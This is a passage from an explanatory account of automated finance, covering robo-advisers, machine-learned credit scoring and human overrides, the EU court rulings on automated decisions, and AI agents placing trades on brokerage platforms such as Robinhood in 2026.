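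The provider must also decide what each group's portfolio contains. Most services start from a method that Harry Markowitz published in 1952, which looks for the mix of investments with the highest expected return for a given level of risk. It requires estimates of each investment's return, how much that return varies, and how closely the investments move together. In the simplest case there are two funds whose returns are unrelated. The mix with the best ratio of return to risk then holds each fund in proportion to

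expected return above cash ÷ volatility²,

where volatility is the standard deviation of the fund's yearly return. Suppose the provider expects shares to return 5% more than cash with a volatility of 16%, and bonds to return 1.5% more with a volatility of 6%. The ratios are 5/256 and 1.5/36, so the best mix has 32% in shares. If the provider lowers its estimate for bonds to 1%, the best mix has 41% in shares.

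Nobody can predict returns to within half a percentage point, so the provider has to use judgement. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) notes that American providers typically keep the exact details secret. Providers also choose which investments to consider. Schwab's list included gold, while Betterment and Wealthfront, two of the best-known independent robo-advisers, stuck more closely to shares and bonds.

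Once the client has approved the plan, most services trade without asking her again. If she has $6,000 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, and shares rise 20%, she has $7,200 in shares out of $11,200, or 64%. The program sells $480 of shares and buys bonds to get back to 60%. This rebalancing has the opposite effect on the market to portfolio insurance, because the program sells after prices rise and buys after they fall. The provider decides how far a portfolio may drift before the program trades.

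Some services also offer tax-loss harvesting. Suppose a client paid $10,000 for a fund that is now worth $8,000. The program sells it and buys a similar fund, and she can set the $2,000 loss against gains elsewhere. At a tax rate of 15%, she saves $300 this year. She will owe that $300 when she sells the new fund, because it cost her only $8,000, but she can invest the money in the meantime. If it earns 6% a year for 20 years, she will be about $560 better off after all taxes. The provider chooses the replacement fund, which must be different enough for the tax authorities to accept the loss.

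The client sees the questions, the finished portfolio and the trades, but she doesn't normally see how the provider weighted her answers, where it put the boundaries between groups, what returns it assumed, or whether it earns more from some investments than from others.

### Schwab's cash

The SEC brought a case against Charles Schwab over how it earned money from its robo-adviser, Intelligent Portfolios. Schwab launched the service in 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory or hidden fees. The service put between 6% and about 30% of each client's money in cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank. The bank lent the cash out at a higher interest rate than it paid the clients.

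Schwab told clients that it set the amount of cash in their portfolios through a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk, but Schwab did not tell them this from 2015 to 2018. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount of cash really depended on how much money Schwab wanted to make. In June 2022 three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

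To see how this can replace a fee, take a client with $50,000, of which 10% is in cash. If the bank earns 2 percentage points more on her $5,000 than it pays her, it makes $100 a year from her, the same as a fee of 0.2% on the whole account. If her other investments return 5 points more than cash, holding the cash costs her $250 a year, though it also lowers her risk. (These numbers are invented.)

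Clients could see the cash in their accounts and could leave, but they had little reason to object to a holding they thought Schwab had chosen for their benefit. The case concerned Schwab's disclosures, so a robo-adviser can still hold a lot of cash if it accurately discloses the cost.

### What clients gained

The Indian tool that D'Acunto and colleagues studied left more to the client. It calculated the best portfolio from the stocks a client already held and up to 15 others, and the client could make all the trades with one click. Clients who started with only one or two stocks roughly doubled that number, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Those who started with more than ten stocks traded more and paid more in fees, but their returns did not improve.

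The tool also reduced some common mistakes, including the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to sell shares that have gone up and keep those that have gone down. Before using the tool, clients were about 2 percentage points more likely to sell a winner than a loser. Afterwards, the gap was about 30% smaller.

People who try a new tool may have been about to change their habits anyway. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore looked at days when the brokerage's staff phoned clients to promote the tool, and compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who missed the call. The biases still fell, and clients with few stocks still bought more of them, but this comparison showed no drop in volatility. It isn't quite as good as assigning the tool at random, because it leaves out clients who answered and weren't interested, while some of those who missed the call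 would presumably have said no too.

Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services manages clients' money directly. A client discusses the plan with a human adviser, who can adjust it within limits, and then a program makes the trades. Rossi and Utkus (2020), in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, followed 82,526 people who had managed their own investments before they signed up between 2015 and 2017. The share of their money in index funds rose from 47% to 83%, and the share in international funds from 10% to 32%. Their returns improved relative to the risk they took, mainly because they took less risk. They also spent about half an hour less a month on the website. Utkus worked for Vanguard, but the portfolio changes are too large and uniform to have much explanation other than the service.

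The average client's fund fees fell from 0.19% to 0.09%, but the service charged most clients another 0.30%. On the median portfolio of $282,000, total fees would have risen from about $540 a year to $1,100. The service fee also covered help with retirement planning.

Vanguard's program cut the average client's cash from 22% to 1%, while Schwab's always kept at least 6% in cash. How much cash an investor needs is debatable, but each program's choice suited its owner, since Vanguard sells funds and Schwab owns a bank.

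The French service gave advice, and clients could accept or ignore each proposal. About 647,000 employees had access to it and 190,000 began signing up, but fewer than 15,000 subscribed, or 2.3% of those with access. Employees who looked at the proposal were more likely to accept it if it differed a lot from what they already held.

Subscribers put 8.7 percentage points more of their money in shares and earned 5.4 percentage points more a year. Brière and Bianchi warn against reading too much into returns over such a short period, and estimate the long-run gain at 2.3 points. More than half of the 5.4 points came from better rebalancing. When a portfolio drifted too far from its target, the service e-mailed the client and suggested a correction. Subscribers then moved about 7 points closer to their target share of equities than people who had declined the service and whose portfolios had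 drifted past the same limit. Unlike Vanguard's clients, they also spent more time on their savings than before, about 4.6 minutes a month. An adviser that asks for approval seems to keep people involved, though very few people wanted one.

Robo-advisers haven't reached everybody who might benefit. Reher and Sokolinski (2024) report in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* that when a big American service lowered its minimum investment, middle-class savers joined but poor ones did not.

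### Why people reject an algorithm or follow it

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran the best-known experiments on distrust of algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, they asked people to predict things such as how well MBA students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some watched a person, and others watched both or neither. They then chose whether to rely on the model's forecasts or a person's. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in a model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

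The same researchers found a partial remedy in 2018. Participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and the size of the allowed adjustment made little difference. They seem to have wanted some control, but not a lot. A provider could exploit this by letting clients change a minor setting while it keeps the important decisions. The French results suggest that control isn't enough to win people over, since those clients could refuse everything and most still didn't subscribe.

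By contrast, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people followed identical advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that experts are more inclined to resist algorithms.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. More recent experiments, including one with a language model, suggest that obvious mistakes put people off more than equally serious ones that are harder to spot, whether an algorithm or a person makes them. This is awkward for investment advice, because a good portfolio loses money in a bad year, which can look like an obvious mistake, while a poor assumption about returns may never be noticed.

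Most of this research used simple forecasts or fixed text. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that users can learn more about an adviser's competence from an open conversation, but that it also gives the adviser more ways to persuade them.

### The return of the human adviser

Having a person involved makes customers more willing to follow a machine's advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The bank gave customers money to invest in personal loans, and each customer made a first decision before receiving advice. Some then got advice from an AI model alone, and others from a banker who had seen the model's recommendation and had the final say.

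The bankers changed many of the recommendations but made them neither better nor worse on average. Customers still followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially on riskier loans. A follow-up online experiment suggested that they did so because they felt more comfortable with the advice, not because they thought it was better. Following it more closely made them more money because the advice was good, but the same reassurance would presumably make them follow bad advice too.

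Human advisers also make clients less likely to leave. Vanguard assigns new clients to advisers mainly according to workload, so *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023) could compare similar clients whose portfolios the same algorithm managed. Clients whose adviser was good at retaining people were about 23% less likely to quit in normal conditions, and the adviser mattered even more in turbulent markets.

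A client who stays invested through a crash often does better than one who sells in a panic, so an adviser who persuades her to stay may be worth paying for. But leaving is also the main power the client has kept. Greig and colleagues' model allows for the adviser either giving her accurate information about the algorithm or just selling it well. Under 5% of clients in Rossi and Utkus's study left each year, which could mean that the rest were satisfied or that somebody had talked them out of leaving.

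Human advisers have biases too. In a survey experiment by Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), professional advisers tended to recommend portfolios like their own, although older and more experienced advisers did so less.

The hybrid services grew larger than the purely automated ones that had started the industry. By February 2019 Vanguard's hybrid service managed $115 billion, against $37 billion at Schwab's robo-adviser, $16 billion at Betterment and $11 billion at Wealthfront. Small accounts are hard to run profitably. In 2017 Betterment managed about $12 billion for 306,000 customers, or about $39,000 each, and a 0.25% fee on that brings in less than $100 a year. Two large banks that had copied the idea gave it up in 2024, when JPMorgan closed its automated service and Goldman Sachs transferred its robo-advice clients to Betterment.

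Workplace plans now offer personalised management too, through managed accounts in which an adviser or a program runs the saver's portfolio. In 2025, 46% of Vanguard's plans, covering 77% of savers, offered this service. Only 7% of all savers used it, and most of the others stayed in a single target-date fund.

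## 2016 to 2026: machine-learned credit decisions and who answers for them

Savers can turn down a robo-adviser, but loan applicants can rarely choose how the lender assesses them. For decades lenders mostly used scorecards, whose points a clerk could add up. Many now use models that computers fit to data on past loans, including hundreds or even thousands of facts about each borrower.

### From a points table to a learned model

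A scorecard subtracts the same number of points for a late payment whatever else is in the file, while a learned model can give it little weight for one applicant and a lot for another. One common method, gradient boosting, builds hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment and whether her credit cards are near their limits. The method fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones and adds up the results.

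These models can use far more information than a scorecard. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese small-business lender whose system uses over 20,000 variables. Machine-learned models also tend to rank borrowers better, though some of the evidence comes from vendors. Credit2B, an American firm that scores business customers, switched from a hand-picked formula to a neural network in 2017. A comparison in which its own managers took part found the network 30% more accurate than large competitors' models.

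The lender's managers lose some control in exchange. If a manager thinks a scorecard's penalty for late payments is too high, she can cut it from 40 points to 25. A learned model has no such entry to edit, though she can still move the cut-off, add a rule on top of the model, or ask the developers to refit it under a restriction, such as that an extra late payment must never lower the predicted risk. But the people who choose the data, the outcome to predict and the restrictions are now the main rule-writers.

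The model's refusals are also harder to explain. If a typical applicant has a 5% predicted risk of default, a late payment alone might raise it to 8%, nearly full credit cards alone to 7%, and the two together to 16%. The late payment adds 3 points if counted first and 9 if counted second. A popular method, the Shapley value, averages over the possible orders and assigns 6 points to the late payment and 5 to the cards. The lender can report both as reasons. But an applicant with both problems who paid off her cards would cut her predicted risk by 8 points, from 16% to 8%, rather than by 5. Shapley values explain the prediction, but they don't measure how much she would gain by changing something.

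### Who gains from better predictions

A more accurate model doesn't help every borrower. Suppose 1,000 people have the same credit score and 10% of them will default. A new model that doesn't use race separates them into 600 with a 6% risk and 400 with a 16% risk, and the lender adjusts its interest rates to match. If the safer group contains 520 of the 800 white borrowers but only 80 of the 200 Black borrowers, then 35% of the white borrowers and 60% of the Black borrowers will pay more.

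*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models for predicting defaults on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In the paper's model of the credit market, machine learning also widened the gaps in interest rates between groups and within them.

This could happen because the model infers a borrower's race from combinations of permitted facts, or because it fits the relationship between those facts and default more flexibly. Fuster and colleagues attribute the change mainly to flexibility. That makes it hard to fix, because a lender can't remove the effect by finding and dropping inputs that stand in for race.

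### Random assignment of car loans

In 2013 one of the ten largest American car lenders introduced an automated underwriting system and randomly assigned each application to either the system or a human underwriter. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) analysed about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to 140,000 loans.

The machine's loans earned a profit of about 29%, compared with 26.4% for the human underwriters' loans. Its borrowers' default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, or about 7% lower than the human underwriters' rate. Its borrowers also paid interest rates 0.44 points higher, which is $66 a year on a balance of $15,000. The lender therefore gained from automation partly at its customers' expense. The profit figures are per loan, and a lender that charges more may win fewer customers.

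The underwriters' incentives explain some of the gap. Lenders compete for each car loan, and this lender placed extra restrictions on risky borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win the business could offer a risky borrower a competitive rate on a loan just under that threshold. Among loans just below 125%, those made by the machine had a default rate 8 percentage points (38%) lower than the underwriters' after three years.

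The machine also did better than the human underwriters on complex applications, where one might have expected human judgement to be most useful. On simple, low-risk loans, Jansen and colleagues found little difference. The machine put the borrower's risk factors into an equation, while the underwriters worked from guidelines on how to value the same factors. The trial is strong evidence for applying a rule consistently, but weaker evidence for machine learning, because the machine was not a learned model with thousands of inputs.

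### Letting people adjust the machine

Most lenders can let employees override a machine's decisions instead of relying on only one or the other. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this with 428 companies that sold goods on credit and used Credit2B's scores to decide how much each customer could owe. In November 2018, a random half of the companies got an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended credit line if they had private information about the customer.

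The companies with the slider moved further from the recommendations, mostly by making many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more at these companies than at the others. All of the improvement came from customers with very little public information, which were private firms with no social media accounts. For other customers, the extra discretion made no clear difference.

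Discretion made late payment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. Accepting more late payment in return for sales may have been reasonable, because orders grew much faster at the companies with the slider and the model did not take sales into account. The test lasted only two months, though, and Costello was on the vendor's advisory board. The companies without the slider could also depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less.

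The Chinese lender relied on loan officers until 2020 and then on AI alone. In mid-2023 it hired new loan officers because a regulatory cap on interest rates had led the AI to reject so many applicants that the business could not grow. An officer now reads the AI's report, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, and makes the final decision.

The officers often overruled the AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved in 2024. Chen and colleagues calculated that the officers' decisions earned the lender less than following the AI's advice would have, by an average of about 0.5% of the loan amount. Yet the officers did better than the AI in 52% of cases, so their mistakes must have been larger on average than their successes. The calculation covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any gains from officers refusing bad borrowers whom the AI would have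 accepted.

Officers added more value when their notes contained information that was hard to put in a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help with repayment. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, had fallen behind their colleagues in the number of loans approved, or were deciding late on a Friday with a weekly target to meet. They also made worse decisions when applications were complicated or when they were tired, including in the half hour before dinner. In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers explicitly on defaults as well as volume. That made their private information more useful and most of the conflicts of interest less harmful, but the effects of complexity and fatigue got worse, perhaps because the job now demanded more thought.

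### When an override helps

Reviewers who rarely override a good model usually make fewer errors than those who often do. Suppose a model gets 950 out of 1,000 applications right. A reviewer who overrides it 20 times and is right in 15 of them reduces the errors from 50 to 40. A reviewer who overrides it 200 times and corrects 40 errors also introduces 160 new ones, which leaves 170. If all mistakes are equally harmful, overrides are worth making only if more than half of them are right.

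*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind each of an algorithm's recommendations. They did not disagree with the algorithm much more often than the other evaluators, but their overrides were better. The lender rejected fewer good borrowers, without a significant rise in bad loans. Evaluators who disagreed too much made decisions worse. Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that most of the gains came from a small number of cases in which the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other.

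Showing people a model's reasons can also make them more likely to accept its recommendation whether or not it is correct, according to several experiments cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025). Both findings can be true, because an explanation helps reviewers who check it against the file and reassures those who don't.

Human review can also find risk that a model has missed. The online lender LendingClub picks some borrowers at random for verification by a person. *Second Opinions* compares borrowers with identical credit profiles and finds that those who went through human review paid higher interest rates. The reviewers' changes also predicted defaults better than the AI's estimate alone.

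People may be most valuable when conditions no longer match the data a model was built on, as happened with mortgage models in the 2000s. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) studied car loans from Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies. These lenders were more likely to automate a decision if the borrower's credit score was above certain cut-offs. Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions near those cut-offs led to similar default rates. Afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three years.

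The direction of that result is more believable than its size, because only 2.7% of all the loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing a cut-off changed the chance of automation by only about 8 percentage points, and the method attributes the whole difference in defaults to that small group of loans. The result is still plausible, because underwriters approved smaller and shorter loans and could allow for the fact that payment holidays had made some credit scores look too good. Lenders that used both methods sent only slightly more applications to underwriters during the pandemic, because they had too few of them. A lender that wants human judgement in a crisis has to keep paying underwriters in the years when they add little. Capital One and Ford Credit had automated nearly all of their car loan decisions, while Nissan still had people make more than half.

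On this evidence, a general right to override the model is worth little and may cost money. The right helps if the reviewer knows something the model doesn't, has time to use it, and is accountable for losses as well as sales.

### When a score counts as a decision

In most of these cases the lender used its own model or could adjust the result. But when a bank buys a score from another company, a borrower it refuses may find that neither firm accepts responsibility, because the bank didn't calculate the score and the scoring company didn't refuse the loan.

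The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed who answers for credit decisions in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked the bureau what data it held on her and how it had used them. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

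The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. It allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but she must then be able to ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan to someone with a poor score.

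The Court worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the law. A borrower could not use her rights against SCHUFA, the credit bureau, and the bank usually couldn't explain SCHUFA's scoring formula. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority but SCHUFA had real authority, and the Court assigned the legal duties to the party with real authority.

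Lenders can still avoid the ruling by making real decisions themselves. A bank that approved most of its loans against the model's advice, as the Chinese lender did, would hardly be drawing strongly on it. A bank whose employees look at every file and almost always agree with the score is harder to judge.

Britain's version of these rules applies only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Sargeant and colleagues point out that a firm could avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer, but that this could increase its risk under discrimination law because reviewers bring their own biases. If a lender sent a person only the applications its model was unsure about, applicants from groups with little past data would face longer waits and less consistent decisions, since models are often less certain about them. Sargeant and colleagues think it legally safer to show the reviewer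 every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones. It is not yet clear whether such warnings improve decisions.

### What a refused borrower can find out

In February 2025 the same European court ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated decision (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

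That kind of explanation is more useful than a list of Shapley values. In the earlier example, the lender would tell the applicant that paying off her cards would reduce her risk from 16% to 8%. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk. These duties include human oversight, technical documentation and checks on data quality. As passed in 2024, the Act applied them from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

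American law requires less detail. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give reasons, usually no more than four, but they don't have to explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in 2022 that using a complex algorithm did not excuse a lender from this duty. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest box on a standard form was not enough if the real reason was something else. The basic duty to give reasons comes from the Act itself, so the bureau cannot abolish it by changing its guidance.

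The bureau has more freedom over how it looks for discrimination. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) reports that the CFPB has moved to end liability under its lending rules for "disparate impact", where a policy formally treats everyone alike but harms one group more without good enough justification. The bureau had already said it would not pursue bias cases on statistical evidence alone. Both changes matter more for learned models than for loan officers, because nobody can establish intent by questioning a model, and a refused applicant can't tell from the four reasons she receives how the lender treated other applicants.

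### The contest over FICO's place in mortgages

Newer models have been slow to replace the FICO score that American mortgage lenders adopted in the 1990s. American Action Forum's *FHFA Credit Scoring Evaluation* (2016) described a review already under way at the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Supporters of change hoped newer models would help some of the tens of millions of Americans without a usable score buy homes. The Forum warned that scoring people on very thin credit records could lead to more defaults. In 2022 the agency approved two successors, FICO's 10T and VantageScore 4.0, the latter from a company set up by the three big credit bureaus.

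Neither came into general use when it was approved. In May 2025, The Capitol Forum's *FICO* (2025) reported that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still required FICO scores, including some from versions about two decades old. The Department of Veterans Affairs and some Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other lenders, had started accepting VantageScore the year before.

Meanwhile, FICO had raised its wholesale price for a mortgage score from $3.50 in 2024 to $4.95 in 2025. Lenders normally buy one score from each of the three bureaus, so the increase added $4.35 per borrower. That was very little compared with the other costs of a mortgage, and a lender that wanted to sell the loan had no substitute for the score. FICO collected another $4.35 million for every million borrowers, while calculating each score cost it almost nothing extra. Lenders also paid for scores on applicants who never took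 out a loan.

In July 2025 the FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 for loans they sold to the two companies. FICO responded in October by offering to license its scores directly to the firms that compile credit reports for mortgage lenders, bypassing the credit bureaus. These firms could pay $10 a score, or $4.95 plus a further fee if the loan closed. FICO said the $4.95 option could halve their cost per score, because the bureaus had been adding a mark-up. Within days Equifax offered VantageScore for $4.50.

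Competition affected prices quickly, but replacing the score takes much longer. Investors need the new scores for years of past loans before they can estimate defaults, which is why Freddie Mac was still publishing such data in July 2026. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also have to set their fees so that borrowers with the same risk are charged the same, whichever formula produced their scores. If a borrower scores 690 on one system and 710 on the other, a lender free to choose will submit the 710. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would then guarantee loans that look safer than they are. Fannie Mae had a similar fear in 1995, when it worried that lenders would send it the borrowers Freddie Mac didn't want.

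Lenders that switched completely from FICO to VantageScore would still depend on the three credit bureaus, which own VantageScore and sell the credit records behind both scores.

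## Since 2023: language models that pick investments and place trades

Unlike a credit model, which does one job, a language model can respond to almost any instruction in ordinary English, including a request for a portfolio. From 2023 savers could ask a chatbot which shares to buy, but they still had to place the orders themselves. In a survey by Sweden's financial regulator, a third of people in their twenties said they could imagine basing decisions about their long-term savings on AI advice (Colliander 2026, *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*). The regulator warned in March 2025 that public AI tools have no duty to act in the saver's interest.

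In 2026 several American brokers let AI agents place the orders too. A saver who copies a chatbot's suggestion into an order form has to see it before buying, but an agent can buy shares before she knows which ones it has picked.

### How an agent reaches a brokerage account

Robinhood, an American broker whose customers are mostly small investors, opened its platform to outside AI agents on 27 May 2026. An agent connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to other software. Robinhood's server sends the agent a list of tools, runs the ones the agent calls, and returns the results.

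Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* originally listed ten tools, none of which lets the agent withdraw money. If a customer types "Buy $200 of Ford stock", the agent can look up Ford's ticker symbol, get the current price, check how much money is available, simulate the order to check for warnings, and then place it.

According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent can read the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in a separate "agentic" account. A customer who has $50,000 at Robinhood and puts $2,000 in the agentic account can normally lose only that $2,000 through the agent's trades. This limit works even if nobody is watching, unlike the one on Knight Capital's account in 2012, which did not block orders. It doesn't protect the customer's data, which the AI company handles under its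 own terms.

Borrowing weakens the limit, because a customer who trades with borrowed money can lose more than she put in. Robinhood gave this warning in its *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release contract for employees who tested the company's own agent.

### Robinhood's rollout

At first, agents could trade only shares, but Robinhood added options and cryptocurrency over the following months. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts. Finder, a comparison site, later put the total at about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trades, or roughly $8,000 per customer.

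Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, writes that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood (2026) gave that number for all uses of its tools, including price lookups. If every use had been a trade, the average trade would have been worth less than a dollar.

On 29 September the company announced Robinhood Agents, which work inside its app and need no outside AI service. The customer names the agent, chooses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and types instructions. Roberts reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood promised it "soon" to eligible customers in the United States.

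Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, spoke of tools that only hedge funds, big banks and quantitative trading firms used to have. A vice-president told investors that "you're at a disadvantage if you're not using Robinhood".

Customers can limit a built-in agent by choosing how much money to put in its account and capping how much it trades at a time. They must also approve each trade unless they turn that setting off, which they can do at any time. Robinhood's credit card for agents is a separate product with its own spending limit.

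Outside agents had weaker controls at launch. Robinhood (2026) said in May that these agents would show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate". It also said customers would get a notification after every trade and could disconnect the agent with one tap. Finder reports that Robinhood is still extending the approval setting to outside agents.

Requiring approval for trades by default is sensible, but users may soon turn it off. Most workers stay in their pension plan's default fund, whose effects are distant, but many refuse automatic contribution increases, which cut next month's pay. Approval requests are an immediate nuisance too, so active traders will probably switch them off fairly often.

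### Instructions that run unattended

Robinhood has also announced Loops, instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly. A Loop could have the agent check the market every morning and buy if certain conditions hold, or look for trades overnight. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, lists Loops as "coming soon".

The employee agreement describes a similar feature, called automations, in more detail. An automation could run as often as once a minute and place one or more trades each time. American stock exchanges are open six and a half hours a day, so one automation could run 390 times. If each run produced one trade and the customer took 30 seconds to check it, she would spend more than three hours a day on approvals. With approvals off, the automation could keep trading until she paused or deleted it.

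Pausing the automation would stop new orders but would not cancel orders already sent. Employees also had to accept that they might not see price quotes and disclosures before a trade, including any that the law requires. These terms were for a test, and those of the public version may differ, but the owner of any agent that trades overnight can't read quotes or disclosures before a trade it makes while they are asleep.

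It is also harder to say who writes the rule. A portfolio insurance program followed a formula that its users could check in advance. An agent follows the customer's instruction as the model interprets it, and the AI company can change that interpretation by releasing a new version. The instruction "Sell if the news looks bad" may lead to different trades next month even if the customer hasn't changed it.

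SoFi's Composer, launched in June, avoids much of this problem by carrying out predefined strategies that the customer has reviewed. Public began rolling out agents in its own app on 31 March. Webull lets customers connect outside agents, which can trade futures there but so far not on Robinhood. On 11 June, Coinbase introduced a tool for agents that trade cryptocurrency, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

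### Who answers for losses

Robinhood states in its disclosures that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents and is not responsible for losses from the agents' decisions. It expects customers to monitor the agents, but warns that AI-driven strategies can be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

That position is easier to defend for an outside agent, which the customer chose and connected. Robinhood chooses which models to offer for its built-in agents and builds the tools they use. In the employee test, it also logged every prompt and action. A company with those records could spot a fault that affects thousands of accounts long before any one customer could.

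Roberts reports Robinhood's view that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that the agent's suggestions and actions are like those of a friend or the internet. Whether that is convincing depends on what the user tells the agent to do. One of Robinhood's examples tells the agent to buy $100 of a particular share whenever it falls at least 2% in a day, which leaves the agent almost no discretion. Another asks it to read the news and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, so the agent picks the shares, as a fund manager would.

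Robinhood also sells a managed portfolio service, Robinhood Strategies, through a subsidiary that is a registered investment adviser and so has a fiduciary duty to its clients. A customer who asks an agent to build and manage a similar portfolio does not get that protection. Robinhood has an incentive to favor frequent trading, because it receives payment for order flow.

On 23 June seven Democratic members of the House sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about such products. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's legal duties, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. One duty they named comes from Regulation Best Interest, which requires a broker to act in an ordinary customer's best interest when it recommends an investment. If neither the broker nor the AI company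 counts as having recommended the investment, the rule may not protect the customer.

The letter asked for answers by 31 July. The blog elmerdata.ai could find no public reply as of 13 August.

Foster and Sherman also asked the SEC to return to a rule it had proposed in 2023 and withdrawn in June 2025. According to PLANADVISER's *What Can the SEC Do With AI*, the rule would have made brokers and advisers eliminate conflicts of interest that arise from their use of AI and similar technology. It would have helped customers whose broker's own agent nudged them to trade too much, but done less for someone whose outside agent misread an instruction, since no conflict of interest caused that loss.

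The SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, does not think AI needs a new set of rules. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he pointed to the SEC's flexible treatment of electronic trading in the late 1990s as an example to follow. FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* reports that the agency may still make rules on when trading software counts as a broker. Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue* reports that the SEC's head of investment management has listed questions regulators may have to answer, including whether a model would have to register as an adviser and how the agency would supervise it.

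FINRA, which oversees brokers, says its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that brokers remain responsible for following those rules when they use generative AI. But FINRA (2026) refers to AI that member firms use in their own business. A broker's duties are less clear when the customer is the one using the AI, and FINRA doesn't regulate the companies that make the models.

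Colliander describes Avanza Sigma, a Swedish alternative to self-built agents in which an algorithm chooses individual shares for wealthy clients. Clients need at least a million kronor and pay 0.55% to 0.85% a year. A licensed firm runs the service, has to check that it suits each client, handles complaints and is accountable to clients, protections that Swedes who build their own agents don't get.

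### Whether the agents make money

Robinhood's published figures cover accounts, tool use and trading volume, but not profits. Much of the other evidence on AI traders comes from backtests, which simulate trades on past data and are meant to use only the information available at the time. A language model's trades may well reflect what happened later, because its training text can include later news about the same companies.

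For example, a model with no skill might pick one of two shares each month, where one beats the market by 2% and the other trails it by 2%. If the model has memorized the outcomes for a quarter of the months and picks at random in the rest, it will pick the better share 62.5% of the time. The backtest will show it beating the market by 0.5% a month, or about 6% a year. With real money, the outcomes haven't happened yet, so it will pick the better share half the time and only match the market on average.

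Testing a model only on the period after its training data ends avoids this problem, but that period is short and luck matters a lot. A common statistical standard requires about

(2 × volatility of the gap ÷ average gap)² years

of results, where the gap is the difference between the agent's yearly return and the market's. If an agent really does beat the market by 5 percentage points a year, and the gap has a volatility of 15 points, the test needs 36 years. Even an agent that beats the market by 10 points needs nine. AI companies replace their models far sooner than that, so a few good months in a live account say very little about an agent's skill.

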